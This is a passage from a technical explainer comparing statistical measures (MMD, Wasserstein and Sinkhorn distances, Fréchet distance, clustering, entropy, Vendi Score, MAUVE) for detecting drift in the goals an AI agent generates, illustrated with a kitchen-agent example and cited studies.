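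Hidden differences in the prompt cause similar errors. Wang and colleagues ran five models with and without an added system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. The weights never changed, so any reported difference was a false alarm about the model. Model Equality Testing raised 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons, and adding a single space caused one for three of the five models. The test correctly detected that the distribution of text had changed, but the change came from the context, not the model.

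Wang and colleagues' own test applies MMD to the choice of tool instead of the wording. Its kernel is 1 when two answers to the same prompt have the same tool choice and 0 otherwise. The test raised one false alarm in the same 15 comparisons and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The equivalent for a goal generator would be to sort goals into kinds and compare the kinds, which should also reduce the effect of wording. However, such a kernel treats any two different kinds as equally dissimilar, so shifts X and Y would both come to 0.18.

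Their results also help in planning how many contexts to save and how many goals to draw from each. With 10 answers to each of 20 prompts (200 in all), their test distinguished 94% of the pairs. With 5 answers to each of 60 prompts (300 in all), it distinguished only 69%. When a kernel compares only answers to the same prompt, having just a few per prompt leaves too few answers to compare, and adding more prompts does little to make up for it.

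## Wasserstein distance and where it disagrees with maximum mean discrepancy

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move across the embedding space to turn the old sample's distribution of goals into the new one. In the kitchen example, shift X moves 0.3 of the probability from cutting to cooking, 1 unit away, so the distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Shift Y moves the same amount to tidying, 3 units away, so the distance is 0.9. Shift Y is therefore 3 times as large as shift X by Wasserstein distance, which grows in proportion to how far the probability moves, but only 2.5 times as large by squared MMD with σ = 1.

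### The transport plan

A transport plan lists how much probability goes from each old kind of goal to each new one. This is the cheapest plan for shift Y:

| From (rows) to (columns) | Cutting | Cooking | Tidying | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Tidying | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New share | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row has to add up to the old share and each column to the new one. Many plans meet those conditions, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, write it as

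Wₚ = (min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ᵖ)^(1/p),

where γᵢⱼ is the amount that the plan moves from old position xᵢ to new position yⱼ, and the minimum runs over all permitted plans. With p = 1, the formula gives the average distance travelled, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance used above. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so long moves weigh more. It is √(0.3 × 1²) = 0.55 for shift X and √(0.3 × 3²) = 1.64 for shift Y.

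Real goals rarely share a position. With 200 goals from each of two checkpoints, there is always an optimal transport plan that pairs each old goal with exactly one new goal, so the calculation means finding the pairing with the smallest total distance.

### Near moves and far moves

Suppose the embedding model placed tidying 30 units from cutting instead of 3. The table compares the measures, with σ = 1 for MMD. In the last row, only 1% of the goals instead move from cutting to a new kind of goal 30 units away.

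| Change | 1-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift X | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.071 |
| Shift Y, tidying at 3 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.178 |
| Shift Y, tidying at 30 | 9 | 16.4 | 0.180 |
| 1% of goals move 30 units | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.0002 |

The Wasserstein distances grow tenfold when tidying moves away, but squared MMD hardly changes. At 3 units, the Gaussian kernel's similarity is already down to 0.01, and it can't fall below zero. The choice of kernel causes this saturation, since with a linear kernel squared MMD would rise from 0.81 to 81.

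The last row shows the opposite risk. Two goals in 200 that land very far away count as much in the 1-Wasserstein distance as the 60 goals of shift X, and more in the 2-Wasserstein distance. Naumann and colleagues describe the exponent p as a control on sensitivity to outliers.

MMD's saturation is useful for measuring how many goals have changed kind, because a goal from outside the kitchen counts the same whether it concerns gardening or tax law. It is a drawback for measuring how far the goals have moved during training. If an agent's goals moved from cutting to tidying and then to something much more remote, MMD from the first checkpoint would rise and then level off, while the Wasserstein distance would keep rising.

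A larger Wasserstein distance is meaningful only if long distances in the embedding space are meaningful. Training a model to place similar texts close together doesn't settle how far apart unrelated texts should be. It may make no sense to ask whether tax law is twice as far from cutting apples as gardening is. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, accept squared straight-line distance as a transport cost only where distances between individual points are meaningful, and warn that badly scaled dimensions can mislead. One check is to sort some pairs of goals by hand into same kind, related kinds and unrelated kinds, then compare their distances. If the unrelated pairs are no farther apart than the related pairs, it is better to cap the distances or use a Gaussian kernel.

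Scaling vectors to length 1 limits the problem by capping every distance at 2 units, so a case like the 30-unit one can't arise. Pairs with cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.45 and 1.34 units apart, the same ratio as cooking and tidying in the example.

A reasonable distance measure may still fail to predict a loss of performance. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on the output of language models they had not been trained on. It compared the embeddings of the old and new text using an approximate 2-Wasserstein distance. It found no statistically significant correlation between this distance and detector accuracy (the two reported correlations were −0.37 and −0.32). In the Amazon monitoring study, by contrast, MMD and error rose together. Using a distance between goal samples to forecast lost skill therefore requires evidence that the distance predicts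 it.

### Reading the plan

MMD's witness function shows which regions of the embedding space gained or lost goals. A Wasserstein transport plan also matches the losses to the gains. For samples of goals, a list of the matched pairs, sorted by distance with the longest first, might show that "slice the potato" is matched with "wipe the counter".

Two hundred pairs are a lot to read, so Kulinski and Inouye group them. They find the pairing that moves the points least overall, join each old point to its partner, cluster the joined pairs, and report the average move in each cluster. They tried this on US census data, with men as the old sample and women as the new one. On average, women were 20% less likely to earn over $50,000. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men were high earners, compared with 38% of the women.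 Clustering men and women separately and then matching the clusters could have missed this gap, because the two sets of clusters might not correspond.

They also measure how much of a shift such a summary explains. They apply the summary's moves to the old sample and compute the squared 2-Wasserstein distance from the result to the new sample. The explained share is 1 minus the ratio of this remaining squared distance to the original one. In the kitchen example, moving every goal by the change in the centroid reduces the squared distance from 0.3 to 0.21 for shift X and from 2.7 to 1.89 for shift Y, so it explains only 30% of each shift.

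The amounts in a transport plan don't show how much each move contributes to the distance, which also depends on how far the probability moves. If the agent moved 0.15 of its probability from cutting to cooking and 0.15 to tidying, the plan would show two equal flows. But if tidying were three times as far from cutting as cooking is, it would account for three quarters of the 1-Wasserstein distance and 90% of the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. Naumann and colleagues divide the total among pairs of points in this way, then divide each pair's part among the dimensions of the space.

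However, a transport plan shows only how to turn one sample into the other with the least total movement, which may not be how the generator changed. Shift Y would look the same if the agent had replaced 0.3 of cutting with cooking and all its old cooking with tidying, but the plan would still show cooking unchanged and cutting becoming tidying.

The choice of p can also change which goals appear to have replaced which. Suppose the example has washing-up goals at (0, 1.5) instead of cooking goals, with the same shares as in shift Y. Under the 1-Wasserstein distance, moving 0.3 straight from cutting to tidying gives a total of 0.9, and so does moving 0.3 from cutting to washing-up and another 0.3 from washing-up to tidying. The software may return either plan or a mixture of the two. With squared distances, the direct move totals 2.7 and the two shorter moves total 1.35, so the 2-Wasserstein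 plan always replaces cutting with washing-up. Kulinski and Inouye warn against reading such explanations as causes. Finding out which goals replaced which requires looking at intermediate checkpoints or the training log.

### Distance that comes from sampling

An estimated Wasserstein distance can't be negative, so it is almost always above zero even when both samples come from the same checkpoint. Two samples of 200 goals from the kitchen agent's starting checkpoint will differ slightly in their shares of each kind of goal, which gives an estimated distance of about 0.12 on average. That is well below the 0.3 for shift X, but not negligible. The unbiased estimate of squared MMD avoids this problem because it can be negative.

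With real embeddings the excess can be far larger. The kitchen agent's goals sit at three points, so two samples overlap almost entirely. Goals spread through many dimensions have no exact matches, so even the best pairing leaves a gap between each goal and its partner. In an extreme case, with 384-dimensional vectors of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, the distance between two samples of 200 from the same distribution would be about 1.3, close to the typical distance of 1.41 between two unrelated goals.

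The error in an estimated Wasserstein distance falls very slowly as more goals are collected. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the 1-Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and the d-dimensional distribution it came from shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving the error therefore takes about 2^d times as many goals, which is roughly a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and a 116-digit multiple in 384. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains that the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a d-dimensional region grows like ε^(−d), so a modest sample leaves most of the region far from any sampled point. Goals from one kitchen probably vary in far fewer than 384 ways, which makes the real rate better, but nobody knows the effective number of dimensions beforehand. *Empirical Optimal Transport between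 Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) shows that convergence can be faster when the two distributions are well separated, so the estimate is least reliable when drift is small.

A permutation test still works because the shuffled samples contain the same excess, but the reported size of the drift needs a correction. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, draw two samples from one distribution and one from the other. They estimate the squared 2-Wasserstein distance as the squared distance between samples from different distributions minus the squared distance between the two samples from the same distribution. This estimate is correct on average if the distributions differ only by a shift of the mean, but too low on average if the later distribution is narrower than the reference, meaning that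 the optimal transport plan never moves points further apart. Subtracting the reference set's own chance distance may therefore hide part of the drift when a goal generator loses diversity.

The excess also depends on sample size, so every checkpoint should contribute the same number of goals. This dependence could affect the live monitor in *SAHOO*, whose drift index gives a weight of 0.29 to the 1-Wasserstein distance between embeddings of a model's baseline and recent responses. These responses are answers to assigned tasks rather than self-generated goals. The recent ones accumulate in a buffer as the model revises its work. While the buffer is small, the distance would be well above zero even without drift, and it would fall as the buffer filled. The index's threshold comes from labelled examples, which could compensate for a constant excess but not for a shrinking one.

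### Sinkhorn divergence, slices and fewer dimensions

Entropic regularisation makes transport easier to compute and to estimate. It adds a penalty to the cost of a plan:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ + ε KL(γ ‖ P ⊗ Q),

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving from xᵢ to yⱼ. The penalty KL is zero when every old goal sends its probability to all the new goals in proportion to their shares, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. A larger ε therefore gives a more blurred plan, which is harder to read as a list of replacements. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the plan by rescaling the rows to match the old shares, then the columns to match the new ones, and repeating until both fit.

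The blurring has a side effect, since even the cost of moving a distribution onto itself is generally no longer zero. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, study a correction for this, the Sinkhorn divergence:

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

As ε approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary transport cost. As ε grows without limit, it becomes half of a squared MMD whose kernel is minus the cost. With straight-line distance as the cost, shifts X and Y have values of 0.3 and 0.9 in the first limit, and 0.09 and 0.27 in the second. The value for Y is three times the value for X in both limits, and neither limit saturates.

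*Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) reports that the error of the Sinkhorn divergence falls like 1/√n, as it does for MMD, but with a constant that depends on ε. A small ε brings back most of the difficulty of estimating the Wasserstein distance. The self-terms in the formula don't remove the excess due to sampling if each compares a sample with itself. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it better to compute them from two independent samples, which doubles the number of samples needed.

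Berthet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prefer a sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects all the points onto a random line, then sorts both samples and matches them in order, which gives the pairing with the smallest total distance on that line. It repeats this for many lines and averages the results. For the kitchen example, the sliced 1-Wasserstein distances are 0.19 and 0.57, so the ratio is still 3. Under mild assumptions, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the dimension. However, the values shrink as the dimension increases, because a random line captures less of any one move. Each line also has its own pairing, so there is no single transport plan to inspect.

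Their experiments used images, not text, but one closely resembles a drift measurement. They took five checkpoints from an image generator's training run and tested how often each measure ranked them correctly by distance from real images. The sliced distance and MMD did about equally well. In another experiment, they mixed photographs of faces into a general image collection at rates from 1% to 10%. With 5,000 or more images, the sliced distance again matched MMD at ordering the mixtures. These results support choosing the sliced distance over the full Wasserstein distance more than they support choosing it over MMD. Also, 5,000 goals per checkpoint is a large sample for most agents.

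Another approach is to reduce the dimensions first, usually by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. *Detecting the Machine* reduced its embeddings to 64 dimensions. That is still far too many for an exact transport estimate, whose error would shrink at a rate of only n^(−1/64), and the paper instead approximated each sample by a Gaussian. Reducing to five or ten dimensions makes exact transport more practical but may discard the direction in which a new kind of goal appears. Fitting the reduction to goals pooled from the whole run is safer than fitting it to the reference set alone, and every checkpoint must use the same reduction.

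### The Fréchet distance

Fitting a Gaussian to each sample makes the 2-Wasserstein distance easy to calculate. The squared distance between the two fitted Gaussians is known as the Fréchet distance:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centroids, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe each sample's spread in every direction, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers who build image generators widely use this formula under the name Fréchet Inception Distance. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls that version an easily computed Gaussian proxy for a Wasserstein-type distance.

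For the kitchen example, the Fréchet distance is 0.11 for shift X and 0.93 for shift Y, while the actual squared 2-Wasserstein distances are 0.3 and 2.7. The Gaussian fit loses nearly two thirds of each distance because a Gaussian has a single smooth peak, and the goals fall into three separate kinds.

Some changes in an agent's goals don't affect the Fréchet distance at all. Suppose half of the goals are cutting and half are tidying. Later, three quarters are washing-up, and the rest are split equally between two new kinds at (0, −1.5) and (0, 4.5). The two samples have no goal in common, and every goal has to move 1.5 units. But their means and covariances are identical, so the Fréchet distance is zero, while squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.54. *FLD+* (2024) shows the same problem using a single Gaussian and a mixture of four with the same mean and covariance.

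The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For 384-dimensional vectors it has 73,920 distinct entries, and 200 goals are too few to determine them. Berthet and colleagues note that image researchers commonly use 10,000 to 50,000 samples for 2,048-dimensional features. LMA3's entire run produced fewer distinct goals than that.

With enough data, the Fréchet distance can be broken down into the contribution from each direction in the embedding space. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) does this for pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with a standard collection of photographs. One of the 2,048 directions, running from cluttered scenes to simple ones with a single subject, accounted for 24% of the distance. More processing steps raised the pictures' score on a model of human preference but also increased the Fréchet distance, and two thirds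 of that increase lay along the same direction. Distance from a reference can therefore grow while individual outputs improve, and the same could happen with an agent whose goals become better suited to its skills.

### Transport, kernels and nearest neighbours compared

The choice between MMD and Wasserstein sometimes makes little difference. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses distances between sets of a language model's internal vectors to decide which parts of its reasoning to reinforce during training. Replacing the 1-Wasserstein distance with MMD changed peak accuracy only slightly. Comparing only the average vectors by cosine gave a peak accuracy of 0.4837, below the 0.4884 of the baseline, which used no such distance.

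*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares several tests more systematically, including its own nearest-neighbour test. That test pools the two samples and counts how often the nearest neighbours of reference points are also reference points. With 200 goals from each checkpoint and one neighbour per reference goal, the count should be about 100 if nothing has changed. Henze's older version counts same-sample neighbours for the points in both samples. The comparison also includes MMD with the median heuristic, the Sinkhorn divergence with a small ε, and Hotelling's T² test, which compares means.

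The first experiment used 250 points from each of two Gaussians, in 2 to 2,500 dimensions, and measured how often each test detected a difference at the 5% level. When only the means differed, MMD and Hotelling's test had the highest power. When only the spread differed, ASK-NN did best and MMD came next. The Sinkhorn divergence was much weaker in high dimensions, and Henze's test lost almost all its power. For goals, a difference in means resembles a general move towards one subject, and a difference in spread resembles a generator becoming more or less varied.

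If the cost is squared distance, the Sinkhorn divergence is probably weak because of high-dimensional geometry. In very high dimensions, the directions from the centre to independent points from these Gaussians are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between any two points is close to the sum of their squared distances from the centre. Every pairing of the two samples therefore has nearly the same total cost. Shuffling the labels also barely changes this total, which leaves little difference for the permutation test to detect.

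For real text, Zakharov and colleagues compared sentence embeddings of human-written and GPT-4 abstracts. Most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. ASK-NN's false-alarm rate could stray from the intended 5% when its threshold came from a formula, but setting the threshold by shuffling the labels brought the rate close to 5%. Human and GPT-4 abstracts are well separated in that embedding space, so telling them apart is easier than detecting gradual drift.

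A harder task was to detect made-up answers by comparing a language model's internal vectors for the prompt and the response. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, for two models on three datasets.

| Test | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.69, 0.60, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.53, 0.68 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 0.58, 0.49, 0.62 | 0.51, 0.47, 0.75 |
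| Hotelling's T² | 0.61, 0.59, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.51, 0.72 |
| Henze's nearest-neighbour test | 0.72, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.75 |
| ASK-NN | 0.72, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.66, 0.54, 0.78 |

MMD beat the Sinkhorn divergence in five of the six comparisons, and ASK-NN beat MMD in five, mostly by small margins. Because the vectors within one prompt or response depend on each other, these comparisons are a rougher guide to independently sampled goals than the GPT-4 experiment.

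When Zakharov and colleagues timed the methods on a graphics processor with 512 to 32,768 points in total, the running times diverged only at large sizes. The time for ASK-NN grew much more slowly than for MMD or the Sinkhorn divergence, which both ran out of memory at smaller sizes. Hotelling's test took almost the same time throughout. Two samples of 200 goals involve only 79,800 pairwise distances, so speed is no reason to avoid MMD or even exact transport at that scale.

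## Clusters, coverage and diversity

MMD and Wasserstein distance each reduce a change in an agent's goals to a single number. Sorting the goals into kinds and counting each kind gives a result that is easy to understand, such as a fall from 100 to 40 goals about cutting in a sample of 200. The goals come without labels, so someone has to find the kinds first, usually by clustering, which groups goals whose embeddings lie close together.

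### Counting goals by cluster

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of clusters the user asks for. It picks k random points as the cluster centres and assigns each goal to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its goals, reassigns the goals, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

To measure drift, one pools the goals from every checkpoint, runs k-means once on the whole pool, and counts how many of each checkpoint's goals fall in each cluster. If each checkpoint were clustered separately, the cluster boundaries would differ and the counts could not be compared. The counts also show cycles. If a generator alternates between types of question, as *R-Diverse* describes, some clusters will grow, shrink and grow again. The permutation test still works because shuffling the checkpoint labels doesn't change the clusters.

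A live monitor has to sort new goals into old clusters, because it can't pool goals that the agent hasn't written yet. Suppose 0.3 of all the kitchen agent's goals change from cutting to gardening, which lies at (10, 0). The nearest centre is cooking, 9 units away, so the monitor would count the gardening goals as cooking and report shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same as after shift X. Recording each goal's distance from its centre exposes the mistake. The monitor can put a goal in a separate group if it lies farther from its centre than, say, 99% of the reference goals are from theirs, and someone can redo the clustering when that group grows.

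Pooling doesn't remove the problem entirely. If k is 3 and the pool contains cutting, cooking, tidying and gardening goals, k-means has to merge two kinds. It will merge cutting with cooking, because they are the closest, and a later shift between them won't change the cluster counts. Setting k higher than the expected number of kinds is safer.

### Coverage and the effective number of kinds

Coverage is the share of known kinds of goal that appear in a sample. The list of kinds can come from clustering or from a checklist, such as every pairing of a kitchen action with an ingredient. In the kitchen example, coverage stays at 3 out of 3 after both shifts, because a single goal is enough for a kind to count as covered.

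Coverage depends heavily on sample size. Suppose 20 rare kinds of goal each make up 0.5% of a generator's output. A sample of 200 goals will include about 13 of these kinds on average, and a sample of 400 will include about 17. If the later sample is larger, coverage will therefore appear to rise even when the generator hasn't changed. Even with equal sample sizes, a rare kind can be missing from one sample and appear in the next by chance. The number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size, roughly estimates the probability that the next goal will belong to a kind not in the sample.

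Entropy also takes account of how common each kind is. If pᵢ is the share of kind i,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The exponential of H is the effective number of kinds, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. Four equally common kinds have an effective number of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the goals and the others 1% each, the effective number is 1.18, although coverage is still complete.

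Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. With 50 equally common clusters and 200 goals, some clusters will by chance receive more goals than others, and the estimated effective number of clusters will be about 44. The error shrinks as the sample grows, so checkpoints need equal sample sizes here too.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates an effective number without clustering. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between every pair of goals in a sample, in which each goal has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the matrix by the number of goals n gives eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

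Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all the goals are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the Vendi Score is 1. If no two of the n goals are at all similar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If the goals fall into kinds, with a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the non-zero eigenvalues are each kind's share of the goals, and the score is the effective number of kinds.

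The Vendi Score is lower when kinds partly resemble each other. With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 1, cutting and cooking have a similarity of 0.61, so together they count as fewer than two kinds. The Vendi Score at the start is therefore 2.41, while the effective number is 2.80. With a narrow kernel (σ = 0.2), the Vendi Score is also 2.80.

### Equal diversity, different goals

The table gives several diversity measures for the kitchen example. Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two goals drawn at random.

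| Measure | Start | Shift X | Shift Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Effective number of kinds | 2.80 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Vendi Score, σ = 1 | 2.41 | 2.27 | 2.54 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.67 |

Shift Y is larger than shift X by both MMD and Wasserstein distance, but it leaves the effective number unchanged because cutting and tidying have swapped shares. The Vendi Score falls by about 0.14 for shift X and rises by about the same amount for shift Y. A monitor that tracked only the effective number would miss shift Y, and one that tracked only the Vendi Score would record it as a gain in variety.

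Each of these scores describes a single sample, but drift is a relation between two, so the scores can't measure drift on their own. A diversity score can measure drift if it is also applied to the two samples pooled in equal numbers. The pool's entropy is higher than the average of the two samples' entropies unless both have the same mix of goals, in which case all three entropies are equal. The difference between the pool's entropy and that average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.059 for shift X and 0.066 for shift Y.

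Shift Y has the slightly higher value because tidying grows from 0.2 to 0.5, proportionally more than cooking, which grows from 0.3 to 0.6. The extra distance to tidying does not affect the value, since cluster shares contain no positions. Using the Vendi Score's entropy instead gives 0.043 for shift X and 0.062 for shift Y. The gap is wider because the kernel gives less weight to a change between similar kinds.

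### Variety, balance and disparity

A diversity score mixes several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them, following Andy Stirling's 2007 framework. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Shift X reduces balance, and neither shift affects variety or disparity.

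Su and colleagues' benchmark, EmbDivBench, tests 21 embedding-based diversity measures on datasets that change variety, balance or disparity one at a time. Every dataset has 10,000 items. The variety datasets increase the number of categories from 10 to 50 in five steps. The balance datasets all have 50 categories, with shares ranging from equal to strongly skewed. In the most skewed one, one category has half the items and the next four share 30%, so the effective number of categories is only about 9, although all 50 are present. The disparity datasets draw their 50 categories from between 10 and 50 broader groups.

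The benchmark has a simulated version, made of clusters of random points in 384 dimensions, and a text version, made of Wikipedia sentences embedded by a small model called MiniLM. In the text version, article topics are the categories and broader domains are the groups. A measure's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the true ordering (1 if they match perfectly), averaged over five random seeds.

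On the simulated data, six measures scored at least 0.9 for all three properties, with little variation between seeds. None did so on the Wikipedia sentences. Su and colleagues sort the 21 measures into four families by the kind of calculation they use. The table shows the measure in each family with the highest score on the Wikipedia sentences, averaged over the three properties:

| Measure | How it works | Average score |
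|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | Entropy of each item's relative distances to all the others, summed over items | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Total squared distance of items from their k-means centres | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Effective number based on similarities | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, scored about half as well on the text as on the simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. It can mislead by scoring a few distant groups higher than a larger number of moderately distant ones. In the kitchen example, if the agent stopped writing cooking goals and divided its goals equally between cutting and tidying, the mean pairwise distance would rise from 1.28 to 1.5, while the effective number would fall from 2.80 to 2.

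No measure responded to only one of variety, balance and disparity, so a change in a single diversity score doesn't show which property changed. Su and colleagues recommend Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion (the total length of the shortest network that connects all the items) for variety. They recommend Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity, which was the hardest property to measure. Graph Entropy scored higher on disparity than MST Dispersion with MiniLM (0.80 against 0.68), but lower when averaged over three embedding models (0.61 against 0.70). Clusters of goals can supplement these scores. The number of occupied clusters describes variety, their shares of the goals describe balance, and the distances between their centres describe disparity.

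The benchmark is an easier test than most training runs would be. Its datasets are far larger than a typical sample of goals, adjacent levels differ by ten topics or ten domains, and it checks only the order of the scores, not their size. Its data is also somewhat noisy. One of the researchers checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences by hand and found that 17.9% did not match their assigned topic.

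The scale of a diversity score matters when comparing checkpoints. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool for these measures and tests it on samples of 1,000 lines of text. The first sample contains only news, and the others add research abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text in turn. The Vendi Score rises from 90 to 138, 179 and 203. Graph Entropy goes from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5, 6,900.9 and 6,902.2. Its maximum for 1,000 lines is about 6,907, so most of its value comes from the sample size, and the datasets differ by less than 0.1%. Anyone using Graph Entropy to compare checkpoints would need to know how much it varies by chance. The Vendi Score is easier to read, but part of its increase may come from adding the domains in order from least to most internally diverse.

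Another difficulty is that adding copies of a common goal lowers the effective number, even if the agent still writes every other kind. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a measure that exact copies do not affect. In its simplest form, the measure is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the shortest network connecting all the items. A copy adds a link of length zero, so the total stays the same. The paper argues that measures such as the Vendi Score have limited ability to distinguish local groups of near-duplicates from broad coverage.

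For the kitchen example, PLDiv is (1² + 3²)/4 = 2.5 at the start and after both shifts, because the same three kinds are always present. It would still be 2.5 if 198 of 200 goals were about cutting, one about cooking and one about tidying. PLDiv is therefore best seen as a form of coverage that accounts for distance. It would not show that a generator was narrowing until a kind had disappeared. With real embeddings, reworded copies add short links, but squaring the lengths keeps their contribution small.

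### How many clusters

The choice of k determines which changes the cluster shares can show. With k = 2, k-means puts cutting and cooking in one cluster and tidying in the other. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2 both before and after shift X, so they don't reveal it, whereas shift Y changes them to 0.5 and 0.5. With a very large k, most clusters contain one or two goals, and their shares vary widely by chance.

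Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe this trade-off mathematically. They study a divergence between two distributions, estimated from n samples sorted into k groups. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the expected error is at most

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k.

The first two terms come from having too few samples per group and grow with k. The last comes from ignoring differences within groups and shrinks with k. When n is large, the total is smallest if k grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so using twice as many clusters requires about eight times as many goals. The formula omits the constants, so it doesn't give an exact k. It also assumes a well-chosen grouping, which k-means may not find.

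Reporting results for several values of k is sensible, since no single value suits every question. LMA3's complex goals, which were all recipes, might form one cluster when k is small and dozens when k is large. An increase in sliced dishes would appear only when k is large.

Clusters can also be unstable. K-means starts from random centres, so one run might divide the cutting goals by ingredient and another by tool. One way to check stability is to cluster the same goals repeatedly and measure how often two runs agree on whether a pair of goals belongs together. This agreement needs a correction for chance, because with many clusters most pairs will be apart in both runs. Repeating the drift calculation with each clustering also helps. If a kind of goal seems to become more common in only two of ten clusterings, the increase may be an accident of the cluster boundaries.

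### MAUVE

MAUVE, introduced in 2021 to test automatically how closely the output of models such as GPT-2 resembled human writing, made cluster counts a popular way to compare the two. The same method can compare the goals that two checkpoints generate.

MAUVE embeds both samples, clusters them together, and calculates each sample's cluster shares, P and Q. It then forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q each lie from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

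KL(P ‖ R) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ).

One divergence reflects text that only people write, and the other reflects text that only the model writes. MAUVE is the area under the curve formed by plotting exp(−KL) for P against exp(−KL) for Q as λ varies. It is 1 if P and Q are identical and smaller if they differ. Pillutla and colleagues also define a simpler summary that uses only the equal mixture, λ = ½. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence calculated above for the kitchen example.

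*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found that clustering contributed more to MAUVE's success than the new divergence its creators had credited. The paper compared 5,000 human texts with 5,000 texts from each of eight systems (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods). It calculated several divergences in two ways, either from k-means clusters with k = 500 or from estimated probabilities of the texts themselves. Every divergence agreed better with human judgements of quality when it was calculated from clusters, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence then did slightly better than MAUVE's own.

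For text from GPT-2, the cluster-based probabilities correlated negatively with the model's true ones, so the clusters did not work by approximating the probabilities of individual texts. The divergence between two distributions of texts equals the divergence between their cluster shares plus the average divergence within clusters. Cluster counts leave out the second part, so they can only underestimate the total. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this omission helps when the ignored details have little to do with quality.

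Human texts were altered and compared with unaltered ones to test which details the clusters ignore. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the altered texts still scored as closer to human writing than the output of the largest GPT-2 model. Shuffling the words had a large effect. Cutting texts to a third of their length had more effect than removing the articles. A change in the length of goals can therefore look like a change in their content.

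Pimentel and colleagues also tried to predict a text's topic from its cluster. This worked reasonably well only when they had fitted the clusters to texts that differed mainly in topic. Clusters fitted to general web text did not separate topics well. Clusters for measuring drift should therefore be fitted to the agent's own goals rather than to a general collection of texts.

MAUVE's usual settings are also unsuitable for small samples. To avoid infinite divergences, Pimentel and colleagues add one imaginary text to every cluster. With 5,000 real texts and 500 clusters, the imaginary texts make up 9% of each distribution. With 200 goals and the same 500 clusters, they would make up 71%, and any two checkpoints would look alike. Keeping the original ratio of 20 pooled texts per cluster would leave only 20 clusters for two samples of 200 goals.

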